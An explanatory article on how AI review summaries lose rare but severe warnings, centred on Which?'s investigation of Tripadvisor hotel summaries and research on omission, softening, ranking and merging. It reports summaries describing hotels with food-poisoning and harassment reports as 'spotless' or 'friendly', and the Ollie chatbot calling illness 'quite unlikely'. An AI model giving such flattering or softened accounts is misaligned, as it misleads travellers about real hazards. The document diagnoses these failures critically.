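# Keeping rare but severe warnings in AI summaries of many sources

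## What review summaries do, and the Tripadvisor case

Multi-document summarization is the task of condensing many texts on one subject into a single short text. Opinion summarization is the branch that deals with judgements, such as hotel reviews. Reviewers disagree, so a good opinion summary has to convey what people thought and roughly how many thought it. Since late 2023, large travel sites have placed such summaries at the top of hotel pages. They write them using language models, which are programs that learn to continue a piece of writing from very large amounts of text. The same method works on incident reports, customer complaints and clinical notes. A *source report* is any one of the texts being summarized.

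Earlier systems summarized reviews in separate, visible steps. *Improving text summarization of online hotel reviews with review helpfulness and sentiment*, published in *Tourism Management*, describes one built for hotels. Classifiers first pick out the helpful reviews, then sort their sentences under six hotel features. The last step labels each sentence positive or negative, and the system uses those labels to build the summary. The labels don't record severity, so "the buffet was dull" and "the buffet put my son in hospital" would both be labeled as negative sentences about the same feature.

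With a language model, most of these steps are no longer visible. A developer puts the reviews into the model's input with an instruction such as "summarize these reviews in 60 words", and the model generates the summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes the probability of every possible next token, given the reviews, the instruction and the summary so far. This procedure doesn't require counting how many guests complained of noise or checking that the summary reflects the most serious review. If there are too many reviews for one input, the developer either selects some of them or has the model summarize them in batches and then summarize the batch summaries. Commercial systems often extract themes first and give the model only those to write up.

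Suppose a hotel has 1,000 reviews. About 600 praise the beach, 300 praise the breakfast, 120 complain about noise at night, and 5 report that someone in the party was hospitalised with food poisoning. Those 5 are *severe warnings*, meaning source reports of death, serious injury, assault or comparable harm, or of a hazard that could cause it. Their *prevalence*, the share of source reports with a given content, is 0.5 per cent. They also barely change the star rating. If the other 995 guests gave 4.5 stars on average and these 5 gave one star each, the hotel's average drops from 4.5 to 4.48.

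Suppose the summary of this hotel says "several guests caught cholera", which no review supports. The model has invented the claim, so the summary lacks *faithfulness*, which requires the sources to support everything in it. Now suppose the summary praises the beach and the breakfast and mentions the noise, but leaves out the hospital stays. Everything it says is supported, but it has an *omission*, which is content from the sources that belongs in the summary and is missing. Omிssions are measured by *coverage*, also called recall, which is how much of the sources' content appears in the summary. *Softening* is harder to define. The line "a few guests had issues with the food" mentions the problem in the five reviews but not how serious it was, and hardly anyone would cancel a booking over it. A faithfulness score would detect the invented cholera claim but probably not the omission or the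 softening.

### The Which? investigation

In July 2026 the British consumer organisation Which? published an investigation of the AI summaries on Tripadvisor, the hotel review site. Its main example was the Riu Palace Santa Maria, a five-star all-inclusive resort in Cape Verde. Tripadvisor's summary described the resort as "popular with many travellers" and its cleanliness as "spotless", with restaurants that "earn rave reviews".

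The reviews further down the same page are very different. When Which? checked in March, it found 102 mentions of food poisoning. Between December 2025 and April 2026, guests posted 32 reviews of one or two stars, and in 14 of them the guest reported that at least one person in their party had fallen seriously ill with some form of food poisoning. One guest wrote that staff had served her raw chicken. Another posted photographs of flies and birds in the buffet food, and a third, whose whole family fell ill, wrote that the hotel had the "potential to take lives". Which? also reported that many guests went to hospital and that one died this year. At least 412 holidaymakers have joined a group legal action over illness after staying there, and seven deaths have been reported since 2023. RIU, the hotel company, replied that its Cape Verde hotels follow the strictest international hygiene standards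 and that outside consultancies certify them.

Tripadvisor also runs a trip-planning chatbot called Ollie. When Which? asked it how likely food poisoning was at the Riu Palace, Ollie replied that it was "quite unlikely" and that the hotel was well known for its good hygiene. Tripadvisor said Ollie draws on reviews selected for detail and recency and matched by language and context. The company also said it was looking into examples where the reviews were for a different hotel. Such a mix-up produces an invented claim about the intended hotel, even if every quoted review is genuine.

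At Kaia Coracesium, on the Turkish coast near Antalya, several guests wrote that they had felt unsafe because male staff repeatedly harassed them sexually, with jokes, gestures and requests to connect on social media. Two reported that an employee had followed their daughters to ask for their account details, in one case up the stairs to the family's room. Tripadvisor's summary described the service as "friendly", and the nearest it came to mentioning these reports was "Lapses [in service] noted by a few". Which? takes the phrase as proof that the system had registered the allegations and played them down. That may be right, but "lapses" could equally have come from guests who waited too long for a drink, and Which? does not trace the phrase to particular reviews. If it did come from such complaints, the summary omitted the harassment reports rather than softening them, and an engineer would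 look for the fault in a different place.

Several guests of another hotel, Garza Blanca in Cancun, reported falling ill, including a wedding party, but the summary described "immaculate cleanliness". At the Occidental Caribe in the Dominican Republic, one guest wrote that half of her 68-person wedding party had fallen ill and that her room smelled of sewage. Others reported having no running water and leaks from toilets on the floor above. The summary mentioned "abundant" amenities first, then "inconsistent" cleanliness and "maintenance issues".

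Which? then compared Tripadvisor with Google. Google's AI overview for the Riu Palace included a warning of "potential for illness", and a second search with the place name Sal added brought up outbreaks of illness, including shigella (a gut bacterium) and parasites, and birds in the buffet areas. For the Britannia International in London, part of the chain that has come last in Which?'s hotel survey for more than ten years, Google's overview included the words "filthy" and "horrendous". Tripadvisor's summary described guests who "often praise the clean rooms" and a "charming" atmosphere, and its worst criticisms were "dated" decor and "inconsistent" service. The two products probably use different sources, though. A line in Google's overview about Britannia being among the country's worst chains reads more like press coverage of surveys than a guest's review. A search engine that can use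 news of an outbreak has an easier task than a system limited to reviews.

### Tripadvisor's explanation and its reply

Tripadvisor told Which? that its system processes the reviews of the previous 12 months, identifies the most common themes and turns them into a short overview, which the company renews every month. The system treats all reviews equally, whatever their star rating, and gives prominence to what reviewers mention most often. The company said that "serious but relatively rare" issues, such as a small number of reports about illness, may therefore not count as a dominant theme, while "great location" and "busy pool" tend to feature prominently.

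So the invented hotel's five hospital stays rank below the beach, the breakfast and the noise, and the overview ends before reaching them. Treating all reviews equally and ranking topics by how many reviews mention them is enough to cause this, even if no one favours the hotel or hides a review. A summary can leave out rare harms and still include criticism. Which?'s *Why you can’t trust Tripadvisor’s Top 10s* describes a restaurant whose Tripadvisor summary mentioned "diminutive portion sizes" and "sporadic quality", which are complaints many diners can share.

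Which? asked whether "I was hospitalised" really carries the same weight as "I had a relaxing stay". Tripadvisor did not answer directly, but pointed to a safeguard that automatically suppresses the AI summary for a listing where travellers warn of serious safety incidents "such as death, drugging or sexual assault". Withholding the summary is only one way to handle such warnings, but it shows that Tripadvisor's systems already sort reviews by severity rather than by number. The company's three examples don't include hospitalisation or harassment short of assault, which would explain why the summaries for the Riu Palace and Kaia Coracesium remained online. There was a death at the Riu Palace, but Which? does not establish that any review on the page reported it, so it is unclear whether the safeguard failed.

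Tripadvisor rejected the premise of the investigation in a formal reply that Which? printed with its press release. It argued that the summaries are snapshots of large numbers of reviews and do not replace them. It said that users can click through to the quotations behind each element or open all the reviews, that the new tools have hidden nothing, and that the suggestion of danger to travellers was unfounded. Rory Boland, the editor of *Which? Travel*, answered that Tripadvisor itself had chosen to put the summaries at the very top of the page, and advised travellers to scroll past them to the one-star reviews. In a later statement to the trade publication PhocusWire, Tripadvisor repeated its position and described the safeguard more broadly, as covering listings with reports of serious safety incidents.

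The rules PhocusWire reports for other companies might not handle the invented hotel any better. GetYourGuide, which sells tours and activities, always includes the most common criticism next to the praise, and at the invented hotel that would be the noise. Google generates a review summary on Maps only if it can identify a consistent theme. Booking.com summarizes properties that have at least 15 written reviews from the past three years, and aims to include both positive and negative themes. Juanjo Rodriguez of the market intelligence firm Lighthouse told PhocusWire that language models pick out what reviews have in common, while a guest wants to know how one hotel differs from the next.

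### How far the case reaches

Which? picked its hotels rather than drawing a sample, and it does not say how many summaries it examined, so its investigation shows that such failures occur on a live site, but not how often. Some of the coverage went further. OECD's *Tripadvisor AI Summaries Mislead Travelers, Downplay Serious Hotel Complaints* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, classes the harm as "realized and ongoing", though the entry's text is AI-generated and the OECD does not present it as an official view. Which? documented sick guests and misleading summaries, but not a guest who booked because of a summary and then fell ill.

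The Riu Palace is also a doubtful example of a *rare* warning, because it is unclear how common reports of food poisoning were. Which? cautions that 102 mentions need not mean 102 sick guests, and it doesn't give the period they cover or the total number of reviews. Among the 32 recent low-rated reviews, 14 (44 per cent) mentioned illness. If food poisoning was anywhere near that common across the year's reviews, a system that reports the most common themes should have included it. Tripadvisor's explanation would then not account for this case, and there would have to be another cause, such as a bias towards praise.

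A study of a larger and more orderly set of hotels gives some evidence of a positive tilt. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared Tripadvisor's summaries for 905 hotels in 21 American cities with the 96,630 reviews that guests had posted over the preceding year. They scored both with VADER, a sentiment tool that rates a text from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels rated around 2.5 to 3 stars and for hotels with few reviews. Quan and Shen suspect that models trained to be fluent, helpful and engaging fall back on pleasant language when the reviews give them little information, but their data don't establish the cause. Part of the gap may come from VADER itself, which adds up scores for individual words and compresses the total, so a paragraph full of praise scores close to +1 almost automatically.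 The study also measures average tone, which five reviews in 1,000 would barely change, just as they would barely change the star rating. The results therefore make a tilt plausible at the Riu Palace but don't show how often summaries omit warnings. Quan and Shen proposed that the US Federal Trade Commission investigate AI summaries across platforms and apply its standards on deception to them.

### What summaries change for readers

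Tripadvisor's defence depends on people clicking through to the full reviews. Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, ran a field experiment on the booking site Trip.com and found that the summary feature raised purchase rates. It also led users to read detailed reviews less and look at more hotels, even though the reviews were still available, as they are on Tripadvisor.

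How much protection this removes depends on how people read reviews before. Someone who reads the invented hotel's 1,000 reviews in random order will reach the first hospital report, on average, at about the 167th review. Few travellers read that many, so most would have missed the warning even without a summary. The people who lose protection are mainly those who would have followed Boland's advice and started with the one-star reviews, where the five reports would probably have been easy to find.

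The fullest study of what happens after booking is by Yujie Wang, Ziqiong Zhang and four co-authors, published in *Tourism Management* in August 2026. *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes its design and results. The researchers studied Ctrip, a Chinese online travel agency that introduced AI summaries in different cities at different times, starting in late 2023. In five cities, they compared the change in ratings at hotels that already had the summaries with the change over the same period at hotels that didn't have them yet. This method, called difference-in-differences, filters out changes that affect all hotels, such as the season. After the summaries appeared, guests' ratings after their stay were lower on average and more spread out. The researchers interpret this as lower satisfaction with the choice of hotel, since nothing suggests that the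 hotels got worse.

To find out why, the researchers ran a randomized experiment. Participants who saw positively slanted summaries had higher expectations of their coming trip. Their expectations about objective attributes, measured using distance, hardly changed. The slant affected expectations about things travellers can't check beforehand and must learn from other people's accounts, which surely include kitchen hygiene. However, the experiment tested a general slant, not the removal of a severe warning from an otherwise fair summary.

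*"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points the opposite way. It followed a set of hotels on both Tripadvisor and Expedia, using Expedia as the comparison when Tripadvisor introduced summaries. Ratings on Tripadvisor rose and became less spread out. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the summaries helping people find hotels that suited them, which led to fewer unsatisfactory stays. The studies may disagree because they used different platforms and comparison groups. Under either result, summaries could still be losing warnings, because an average rating can improve while five families in a thousand go to hospital.

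Ratings can also shift because different people write the reviews. Nordqvist reports a second study from 2026, in *Decision Support Systems*, which estimated that new reviews on Tripadvisor fell by 27.5 per cent after the site introduced AI summaries for hotels in Singapore. Favourable reviews fell more steeply. If satisfied guests on Ctrip also stopped writing reviews, the average rating there would have dropped without anyone being less satisfied. The effect on severe warnings is mixed. Each new summary draws on fewer reviews, but the guests who kept contributing in Singapore wrote longer reviews with fewer general remarks and more specific topics.

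## Finding the step at which a warning is lost

The public can see only the Riu Palace's reviews and its finished summary, so outsiders can't tell where the reports of food poisoning dropped out. The people who run such a system can find out by saving what each step produces, such as the list of selected reviews, the table of themes and the draft summaries. The warning was lost in the step right after the last output that still contains it.

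One run isn't enough, because a language model can write different summaries from the same reviews. Over 20 runs, the warning might disappear at the grouping step 12 times and at the rewording step 3 times. It helps to measure each step's *pass rate*, the share of warnings entering the step that also come out of it. If a single prompt produces the whole summary, there are no intermediate results to save, so the developer has to change one thing in the input at a time and see how the summary changes.

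### Choosing which reviews the model reads

A warning can disappear before any model reads it. Suppose a developer draws 100 of the invented hotel's 1,000 reviews at random. The chance that the sample misses all 5 hospital reports is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × (898/998) × (897/997) × (896/996) ≈ 0.59,

so the chance that it contains at least one is about 41 per cent. Even then, four out of five such samples contain exactly one report, and the model gets one guest's complaint instead of a pattern. Reading 200 reviews raises the chance to 67 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the developer would need about 450.

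A limit of 200 is realistic. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that writes review summaries for the furniture retailer Wayfair. The system finds the five themes that a product's reviews mention most. If the product has more than 200 reviews, it then draws 200 in proportion to how often each theme occurs with each sentiment, to preserve the relative prominence of opinions. At the invented hotel, the hospital reports would get about one of the 200 places on average, and only if their theme was among the top five.

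Choosing a "representative" subset of reviews can still lose a rare warning. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) evaluates a subset by how well it covers the topics of the full set and how similar the resulting summaries are. Dropping the five reviews in 1,000 that mention hospital stays would hardly affect either measure. If the summary of all 1,000 reviews also leaves out the hospital stays, the two summaries can match perfectly.

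This loss is easy to trace, because the five reviews are missing from the list of inputs. A developer can then force those reviews into the sample and rerun the other steps unchanged. If the warning now appears, only the selection step was losing it. If it doesn't, a later step loses it too, and reading more reviews won't be enough.

### Reading a long input

A review in the input doesn't necessarily affect the summary. With models from 2023, its position mattered a great deal. When only one of many documents held the answer to a question, GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 percentage points if that document was in the middle. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-examines this result. Summaries showed a similar pattern. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) gave models ten news articles about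 the same event, and the summaries from the more faithful models drew mostly on the first and last.

The order of the input can also favour a whole group of writers. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (Olabisi and Agrawal, 2024) tested seven models on five-sentence summaries of 90 tweets, 30 from each of three American dialect groups. It measured how similar each summary was to each group's tweets, on a scale where 1 means identical in content. The gap between the best- and worst-represented groups averaged 0.04 when the tweets were shuffled, and rose to between 0.09 and 0.14 when each group's tweets were placed together. The group that came first usually benefited, though Claude 3 Opus was barely affected by the order. A hotel site that sorts reviews by date creates similar blocks, because guests who fall ill in the same outbreak will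 post within a few weeks of each other.

The position of a document affects newer models much less. Li and colleagues placed the one useful document at five different positions among 20 and asked 500 questions per language. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2.1 points between its best and worst positions, while the very small Qwen3-1.7B varied by 6.8 points. The very large DeepSeek-V4 still varied by 6.2 points in Arabic, which matters for a hotel whose guests write in many languages. The DeepSeek models' accuracy varied less when they reasoned at length before answering.

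These tests ask questions, though, which tell the model what to look for, and a summarizer gets no such hint about the hospital stays. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is closer to the hotel case because it tested models on summarizing up to 1,000 opinions on a public issue. For GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B, an opinion's place in the list had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it. The study averaged over blocks of 20 opinions, which is enough to rule out a strong general preference for the start or end of the list but wouldn't reveal the loss of one particular review.

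A warning's position within a single review can also matter. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) split product reviews into thirds and compared each third with the model's summary. In 5 to 8 per cent of cases, the summary was markedly closer to the opening third than to the middle. A guest who describes a holiday in chronological order may not mention a hospital visit until the last paragraph, so a summary based mostly on the opening could omit it.

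If position is the cause, the warning will appear in some orderings and vanish in others. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) tested the effect of order by having Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, one supportive, one neutral and one opposed, in all six possible orders. By one measure of similarity in meaning, the summaries were slightly closer to whichever article came first, but measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no significant effect. Trying every order of 1,000 reviews is impossible, but a developer can adapt this test by moving the five hospital reports to the start, the middle and the end while keeping the other reviews in the same order.

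The developer can also give the model the same 1,000 reviews and ask whether any guest reports going to hospital. If it lists the five reviews that its summary left out, it can find them, and the developer should look first at how it chooses and words what goes into the summary. The check isn't conclusive, because the model may find the reviews only when asked to look for them.

### Grouping reviews into themes

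Wayfair's system first handles each review separately. A prompt extracts up to five aspects (features of the product) and labels the reviewer's view of each as positive, mixed or negative. If a hotel review covered the beach, the pool, the room, the staff, the breakfast and a night in hospital, this limit would exclude at least one of the six, which could be the night in hospital.

A second prompt merges rare aspects into broader ones. For example, "shipping speed" and "packaging condition" can both become "delivery". In the data that Boytsov and colleagues released, merging cut the number of aspects from 178,054 to 19,014. Aspects that occur more than 30 times across a whole batch of products keep their own names. In a version for hotel reviews, "food poisoning" might survive because guests at many hotels report it, but a hazard peculiar to one hotel, such as a leaking gas heater, would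 probably end up under "room".

Merging can replace the warning with praise, which is worse than hiding it. Suppose the five hospital reports go under "food" with the 300 reviews that praise the breakfast. Now 98 per cent of the theme's 305 mentions are positive, and the summary will be that guests love the food. Every number in the theme table is correct, and the sources support that statement.

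The saved notes on the individual reviews mention illness, but the saved theme table has no entry for it, so the warning was lost between the two. Running the system once with merging switched off shows whether merging removed it. If "food poisoning" then appears in the table but still doesn't reach the summary, the ranking is the next step to check.

### Ranking themes by frequency

Even when food poisoning is a theme of its own, a ranking by frequency like the one Tripadvisor describes will drop it. Guests at the invented hotel will have written more often about the beach, the breakfast, the noise, the pool and the staff, so a rule that keeps the five most frequent themes removes the warning every time. Better reading or a better model can't change that. When the warning is lost at this step, the table of themes lists food poisoning with a count below the cut-off.

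Even without an explicit rule, summaries favour what many sources have in common. Huang and colleagues built the DiverseSumm test from 245 news stories with ten articles each. For every story, they prepared questions that the articles answered differently, then checked how many of the answers each summary contained. GPT-4's summaries were 96 per cent faithful but covered only 37 per cent of the answers. Summaries were more likely to include answers that appeared in more articles. The researchers had tuned their prompts to bring out diverse information, so a request for common themes can't explain the result.

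They also found that models with room for all ten articles did better on frequent answers, while models with less room did better on rare ones. For the models with less room, the researchers first picked out five important sentences per article, which may guarantee each source a place in the input. But the two groups used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of picking sentences. The rarest answers in DiverseSumm appeared in one article out of ten, making them 20 times as common as the hospital stays.

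The deliberation study's scale was closer to the hotel's. The researchers collected 1,000 written opinions on each of two questions, one about American tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They asked every participant whether their view differed from most people's in the country. A model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Self-declared minority opinions scored lower with every summarizing model. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI.

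People can be wrong about whether their opinion is in the minority, so the researchers also used a program to find opinions with unusual content. Over ten questions with 300 opinions each, unusual opinions scored 0.036 lower on average than the rest. For groups of the same size picked at random, the difference was 0.001. The average gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the models, which suggests that switching suppliers wouldn't help much.

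These gaps are consistent, but it is hard to tell from them how many reports were lost. An average difference of 0.036 could mean that summaries represent all unusual opinions slightly worse, or that they drop a few completely. The scoring model's ratings also agree only moderately with people's (a correlation of about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Some gap is also unavoidable in any short text, because one sentence about a common view represents hundreds of people.

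A minority opinion also differs from a severe warning. One of the unusual answers in the study came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and a short summary of how AI has changed people's lives can leave that out without harming anyone. Many of the self-declared minority answers were hesitant, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", and the researchers suggest that this made them easier to overlook. A guest's report that her son spent two nights on a drip contains no such hesitation. Summaries might therefore keep reports of hospital stays more often than these minority opinions, but the study can't show whether they do.

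#### Does it matter that warnings are negative?

If summaries tended to give complaints extra space, that could make up for some of the loss. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, tested 13 language models for this, using Amazon reviews among other texts. They split each summary into simple statements, and a second program estimated the probability that each review supports each statement. In their measure, *p* is the average of these probabilities over all reviews, and *p*ₖ is the average over the reviews in group *k* (negative, neutral or positive). The score for a single summary, called Equal Coverage, is the mean of |*p* − *p*ₖ| over the groups, and zero means the summary covers all groups equally.

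A second measure, Coverage Parity, measures consistent bias across many summaries. It takes the difference between each review's coverage and *p*, averages these differences for each sentiment across the collection, and then takes the absolute value of each average. A system that favoured complaints in half of its summaries and praise in the other half would do badly on Equal Coverage but well on Coverage Parity.

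On the Amazon reviews, most models over-represented negative reviews and under-represented positive ones. This seems to conflict with the positive tilt Quan and Shen found on Tripadvisor, but the difference is partly explained by how Li, Zhang and colleagues balanced their data, making sets with mostly negative reviews as common as sets with mostly positive ones. When they analysed the two kinds of set separately, almost all models over-represented whichever sentiment dominated. On the mostly positive sets, which resemble a popular hotel's reviews, five of the six models with reported figures under-represented the negative reviews, the exception being GPT-3.5. Each set had only eight reviews, so a single complaint made up 12.5 per cent of the input.

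These measures also fail to detect when a summary softens a warning. They are based on whether a review supports what the summary says, and a review about a hospital stay does support "a few guests had issues with the food", so the softened line would count as good coverage of the warning.

To test the effect of frequency, a developer can change the number of hospital reports from 5 to 20 to 120 while keeping their wording the same. If the warning starts to appear in the summary when it is as common as the complaints about noise, it was being left out because it was rare.

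### Fitting the length limit

Ranking causes losses only because the summary's length is limited. Wayfair's summaries are 300–500 characters, roughly 50 to 80 words, which leaves 10 to 16 words for each of the five themes. Adding a clause about a hospital stay means cutting something that hundreds of people mentioned.

Models can also stop early without being told to. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models to list the relevant points from sets of 2 to 10 documents, with no limit on the number of points. As the number of documents grew, recall fell, and so did the ratio of the number of points the models wrote to the number they should have written. This is a different problem from failing to read the documents, and it needs a different remedy.

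A newer model won't necessarily write longer summaries. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote summaries that were shorter and more abstract than other models' and may have contained fewer of the details people marked as important. The models were summarizing videos, so the finding may not carry over to reviews.

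To find where a warning was lost, a tester can request summaries of 60, 120 and 600 words, keeping everything else the same. A warning that is missing at 60 words but appears at 120 was just below the cut-off. If it is still missing at 600, the model either never found it or ranked it below many minor details.

### Rewording

A warning that survives all of this can still be weakened to "some guests mentioned stomach trouble". Alessa and colleagues measured a related change by having four language models summarize 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews, one text at a time. They used another model to label every text and summary as positive, neutral or negative. In about 22 per cent of cases, the summary had a different label from its source. For product reviews, three of the models changed the label in 14 to 16 per cent of cases, and the small model Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5 per cent.

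In the reviews, most of the changes were towards neutral, from both positive and negative. GPT-3.5 turned a positive review neutral in 7.4 per cent of all summaries, a negative review neutral in 3.9 per cent and a negative review positive in 1.4 per cent. Because these are shares of all summaries, they don't show whether positive reviews were changed more often than negative ones. If only a fifth of the reviews were negative, the model would have made about one negative review in four neutral or positive.

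The true rate of softening could be higher, because three labels are too coarse to detect most of it. For example, they would miss a change from "my son was in hospital for two days" to "the food disagreed with my son", because both are negative. The four models are also small or old by 2026 standards, and each summary had a single source. One of the remedies that Alessa and colleagues tested lowers the probability of negative words while the model is writing, and aims to keep the tone of a summary close to its source. Developers should be careful with this remedy, because warnings need negative words.

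A summary can also lose specific details while keeping the same tone. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) tested whether three models kept patients' ages when combining the abstracts of medical studies into one overview. The models kept less information about age for adults than for children or older people. A treatment that is safe for adults can harm a child, so a sentence that no longer says whom the researchers studied can mislead a doctor even if it is otherwise accurate. Similarly, "Guests fell ill" leaves out important information if all the guests who fell ill were toddlers.

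If the notes from the previous step mention a hospital but the summary mentions "issues", the warning was lost in rewording. To test the writing step alone, a developer can skip the earlier steps and give the model a short, correct list of themes that includes "5 guests went to hospital with food poisoning". Any softening must then come from the writing step. For the "lapses" in the Kaia Coracesium summary, the saved notes would show whether the harassment reports reached this step.

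### Merging partial summaries

Suppose a system summarizes the 1,000 reviews in 20 batches of 50 and then merges the results. The five hospital reports have a 59 per cent chance of all being in different batches. Each report then makes up 2 per cent of its batch, whereas all five together make up only 0.5 per cent of the full set. Splitting the input can therefore help a model notice a warning.

Each later round of merging can also lose the warning, so the number of rounds matters. Suppose that each round keeps the warning with a probability of 0.8, a figure invented for illustration. After three rounds, the chance that the warning is still there is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. If a system adds 20 batches one at a time to a running summary, it rewrites the content of the first batch 19 times, and a warning in that batch has a 1.4 per cent chance of surviving. Merging the batches in pairs,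 and then the results in pairs, takes five rounds and keeps 33 per cent of warnings. Merging five at a time takes two rounds and keeps 64 per cent, though a merge of five texts may well lose more than a merge of two. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) gives the same reason for merging in parallel: each extra round is another chance to lose or invent something.

Merging can also lose track of how many guests were affected. Five batch summaries may each mention one sick guest. Unless the summaries include numbers or review identifiers, the merging step can't distinguish five sick guests from one guest mentioned several times, and it may treat the illness as an isolated complaint.

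Merging summaries also doesn't reliably prevent the neglect of middle passages. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to address this with summaries of summaries, which had varying success. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) offers an alternative that carries passages from the original text along with the summaries at every level. Developers can also use this as a test. If the warning survives when the original reviews are included with the summaries and disappears when they aren't, repeated rewriting caused the loss. Otherwise, searching the saved summaries will show the last round that contained the warning.

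### How the losses multiply

To reach the reader, a warning has to pass every step, so the pass rates multiply. Sampling 100 reviews keeps the hospital stays 41 per cent of the time, and three rounds of merging keep 51 per cent of what enters them. A system that does both keeps 21 per cent. If grouping and rewording also pass 80 per cent each, the figure falls to 13 per cent:

| Step | Pass rate | Chance that the warning has survived so far |
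|---|---|---|
| Sampling 100 of 1,000 reviews | 0.41 | 41% |
| Grouping into themes | 0.80 | 33% |
| Three rounds of merging | 0.51 | 17% |
| Rewording | 0.80 | 13% |

Only the first figure follows from the numbers at the hotel. The others are assumptions that a developer would replace with measurements.

The table is useful for deciding which step to fix. Perfect rewording would raise the result from 13 to 17 per cent, while reading all the reviews would raise it to 33. But if the system also keeps only the five most frequent themes, the pass rate of that step is zero, so the result stays at zero however much the other steps improve. A step like this is probably the most important thing to check for first, and checking only requires reading the design.

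Multiplying the pass rates assumes that a warning's chance of surviving one step doesn't depend on whether it survived the others. In practice, a bluntly worded warning is more likely to survive each step than a vague one. Suppose half the warnings are blunt and always survive a merge, while the other half are vague and survive 60 per cent of the time. The average pass rate is still 80 per cent, but after three rounds 61 per cent of the warnings remain instead of 51. All the lost warnings are vague ones, of which only 22 per cent survive.

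Pass rates measured from a few trials are also imprecise. If a warning survives a merge in 16 out of 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent, so the chance that the warning survives three rounds of merging could be anywhere from 18 to 84 per cent. A tester can get a better estimate by planting warnings and running many more trials.

### What causes the losses

Knowing the step at which a warning was lost doesn't always explain why it was lost. If a summary produced with a single prompt leaves out the hospital stays, the cause could be the instruction, the model's training, the length of the input or a tendency towards mild wording.

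The instruction is the best-documented cause, because developers write it down. Wayfair's top-five rule is one example. Another is the prompt Belem and colleagues used in one version of their test, which asked only for points that several documents shared, on the grounds that these are more trustworthy. The models responded with shorter summaries. Requiring agreement between sources is a sensible defence against misinformation in the news, but it excludes the first guest's report of a gas leak. A developer can test this cause by removing the request for common themes. DiverseSumm suggests that this won't be enough, since frequent answers had an advantage in its tests even with prompts designed for diversity.

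That remaining advantage might come from habits that models learned from examples. Huang and colleagues point out that in earlier collections of summaries used to train and test summarizers, the task is to report the information on which sources agree. A model trained on such examples could favor consensus even when nobody asks it to. This is plausible but still conjecture, because none of the experiments here compared models trained on different kinds of summaries, and Li, Zhang and colleagues leave the effect of training data to future work. Repetition could also matter without any learned habit, because a model has 300 chances to pick up a point that occurs in 300 reviews.

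Limits of attention over long inputs are well established for older models and still measurable in small ones, but they are a weaker explanation for a lost warning in a large model in 2026. The GPT-5.2 results cover only 20 documents and a direct question, though, and the 1,000-opinion test of position covered only two models, so a developer with a very long input should still run the reordering check.

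Studies only partly show a preference for balanced wording. Alessa and colleagues showed that summaries drift towards neutral, but not why. People often ask for neutrality. Ma's prompt requested a neutral overview without "emotional expressions", and the deliberation study counts neutrality as a mark of quality. Training on human preferences may also encourage it, and Quan and Shen suspect something similar behind Tripadvisor's pleasant tone. But they describe a bias towards praise, while the product review summaries mostly drifted to the middle from both directions. These could be separate effects, and either would soften a warning.

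None of these experiments varied severity and frequency separately. DiverseSumm varied how many articles contained an answer, and the deliberation study compared common opinions with uncommon ones, but neither compared a grave report with a trivial one that was equally rare. That comparison would take four versions of the hotel's reviews, in which either 5 or 120 reviews report either a hospital stay or cold coffee and everything else is the same. If the summary omits both problems at 5 reviews and includes both at 120, the summarizer is responding only to frequency. If the hospital stay appears at 5 and the coffee doesn't, the model already gives some weight to severity, and the developer mainly needs to ensure that earlier steps don't remove the report.

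## Deciding which reports must be kept whatever their number

A developer can decide in advance that a rare report of a hospital stay matters more than a rare report of cold coffee. Drug regulators made this kind of decision decades ago. They sort reports by what happened to the patient before counting them.

### How drug safety defines a serious reaction

The rules are in ICH E2A, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common technical standards for medicines. The American edition is the FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995). It classes an untoward medical event as serious if the event

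- results in death,
- is life-threatening,
- requires a hospital stay or prolongs one,
- results in persistent or significant disability, or
- is a birth defect.

"Life-threatening" means the patient was at risk of death at the time. It doesn't cover an event that might have killed the patient had it been worse. Doctors can also class an event as serious if it endangers the patient or needs treatment to prevent one of the listed outcomes. The guideline's examples include drug dependency and convulsions that don't lead to a hospital stay.

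*Serious* is different from *severe*, which describes intensity. A severe headache may have little medical importance, while a mild heart attack can put someone in hospital. Only seriousness determines what companies have to report. Hotel reviews need the same distinction. One guest calls a two-hour wait for a room "the worst nightmare of our lives", and another mentions in a four-star review that her son spent two nights in hospital and that the staff were kind. A sentiment score would rate the first review as worse. The severe warnings at the invented hotel are serious in the drug-safety sense.

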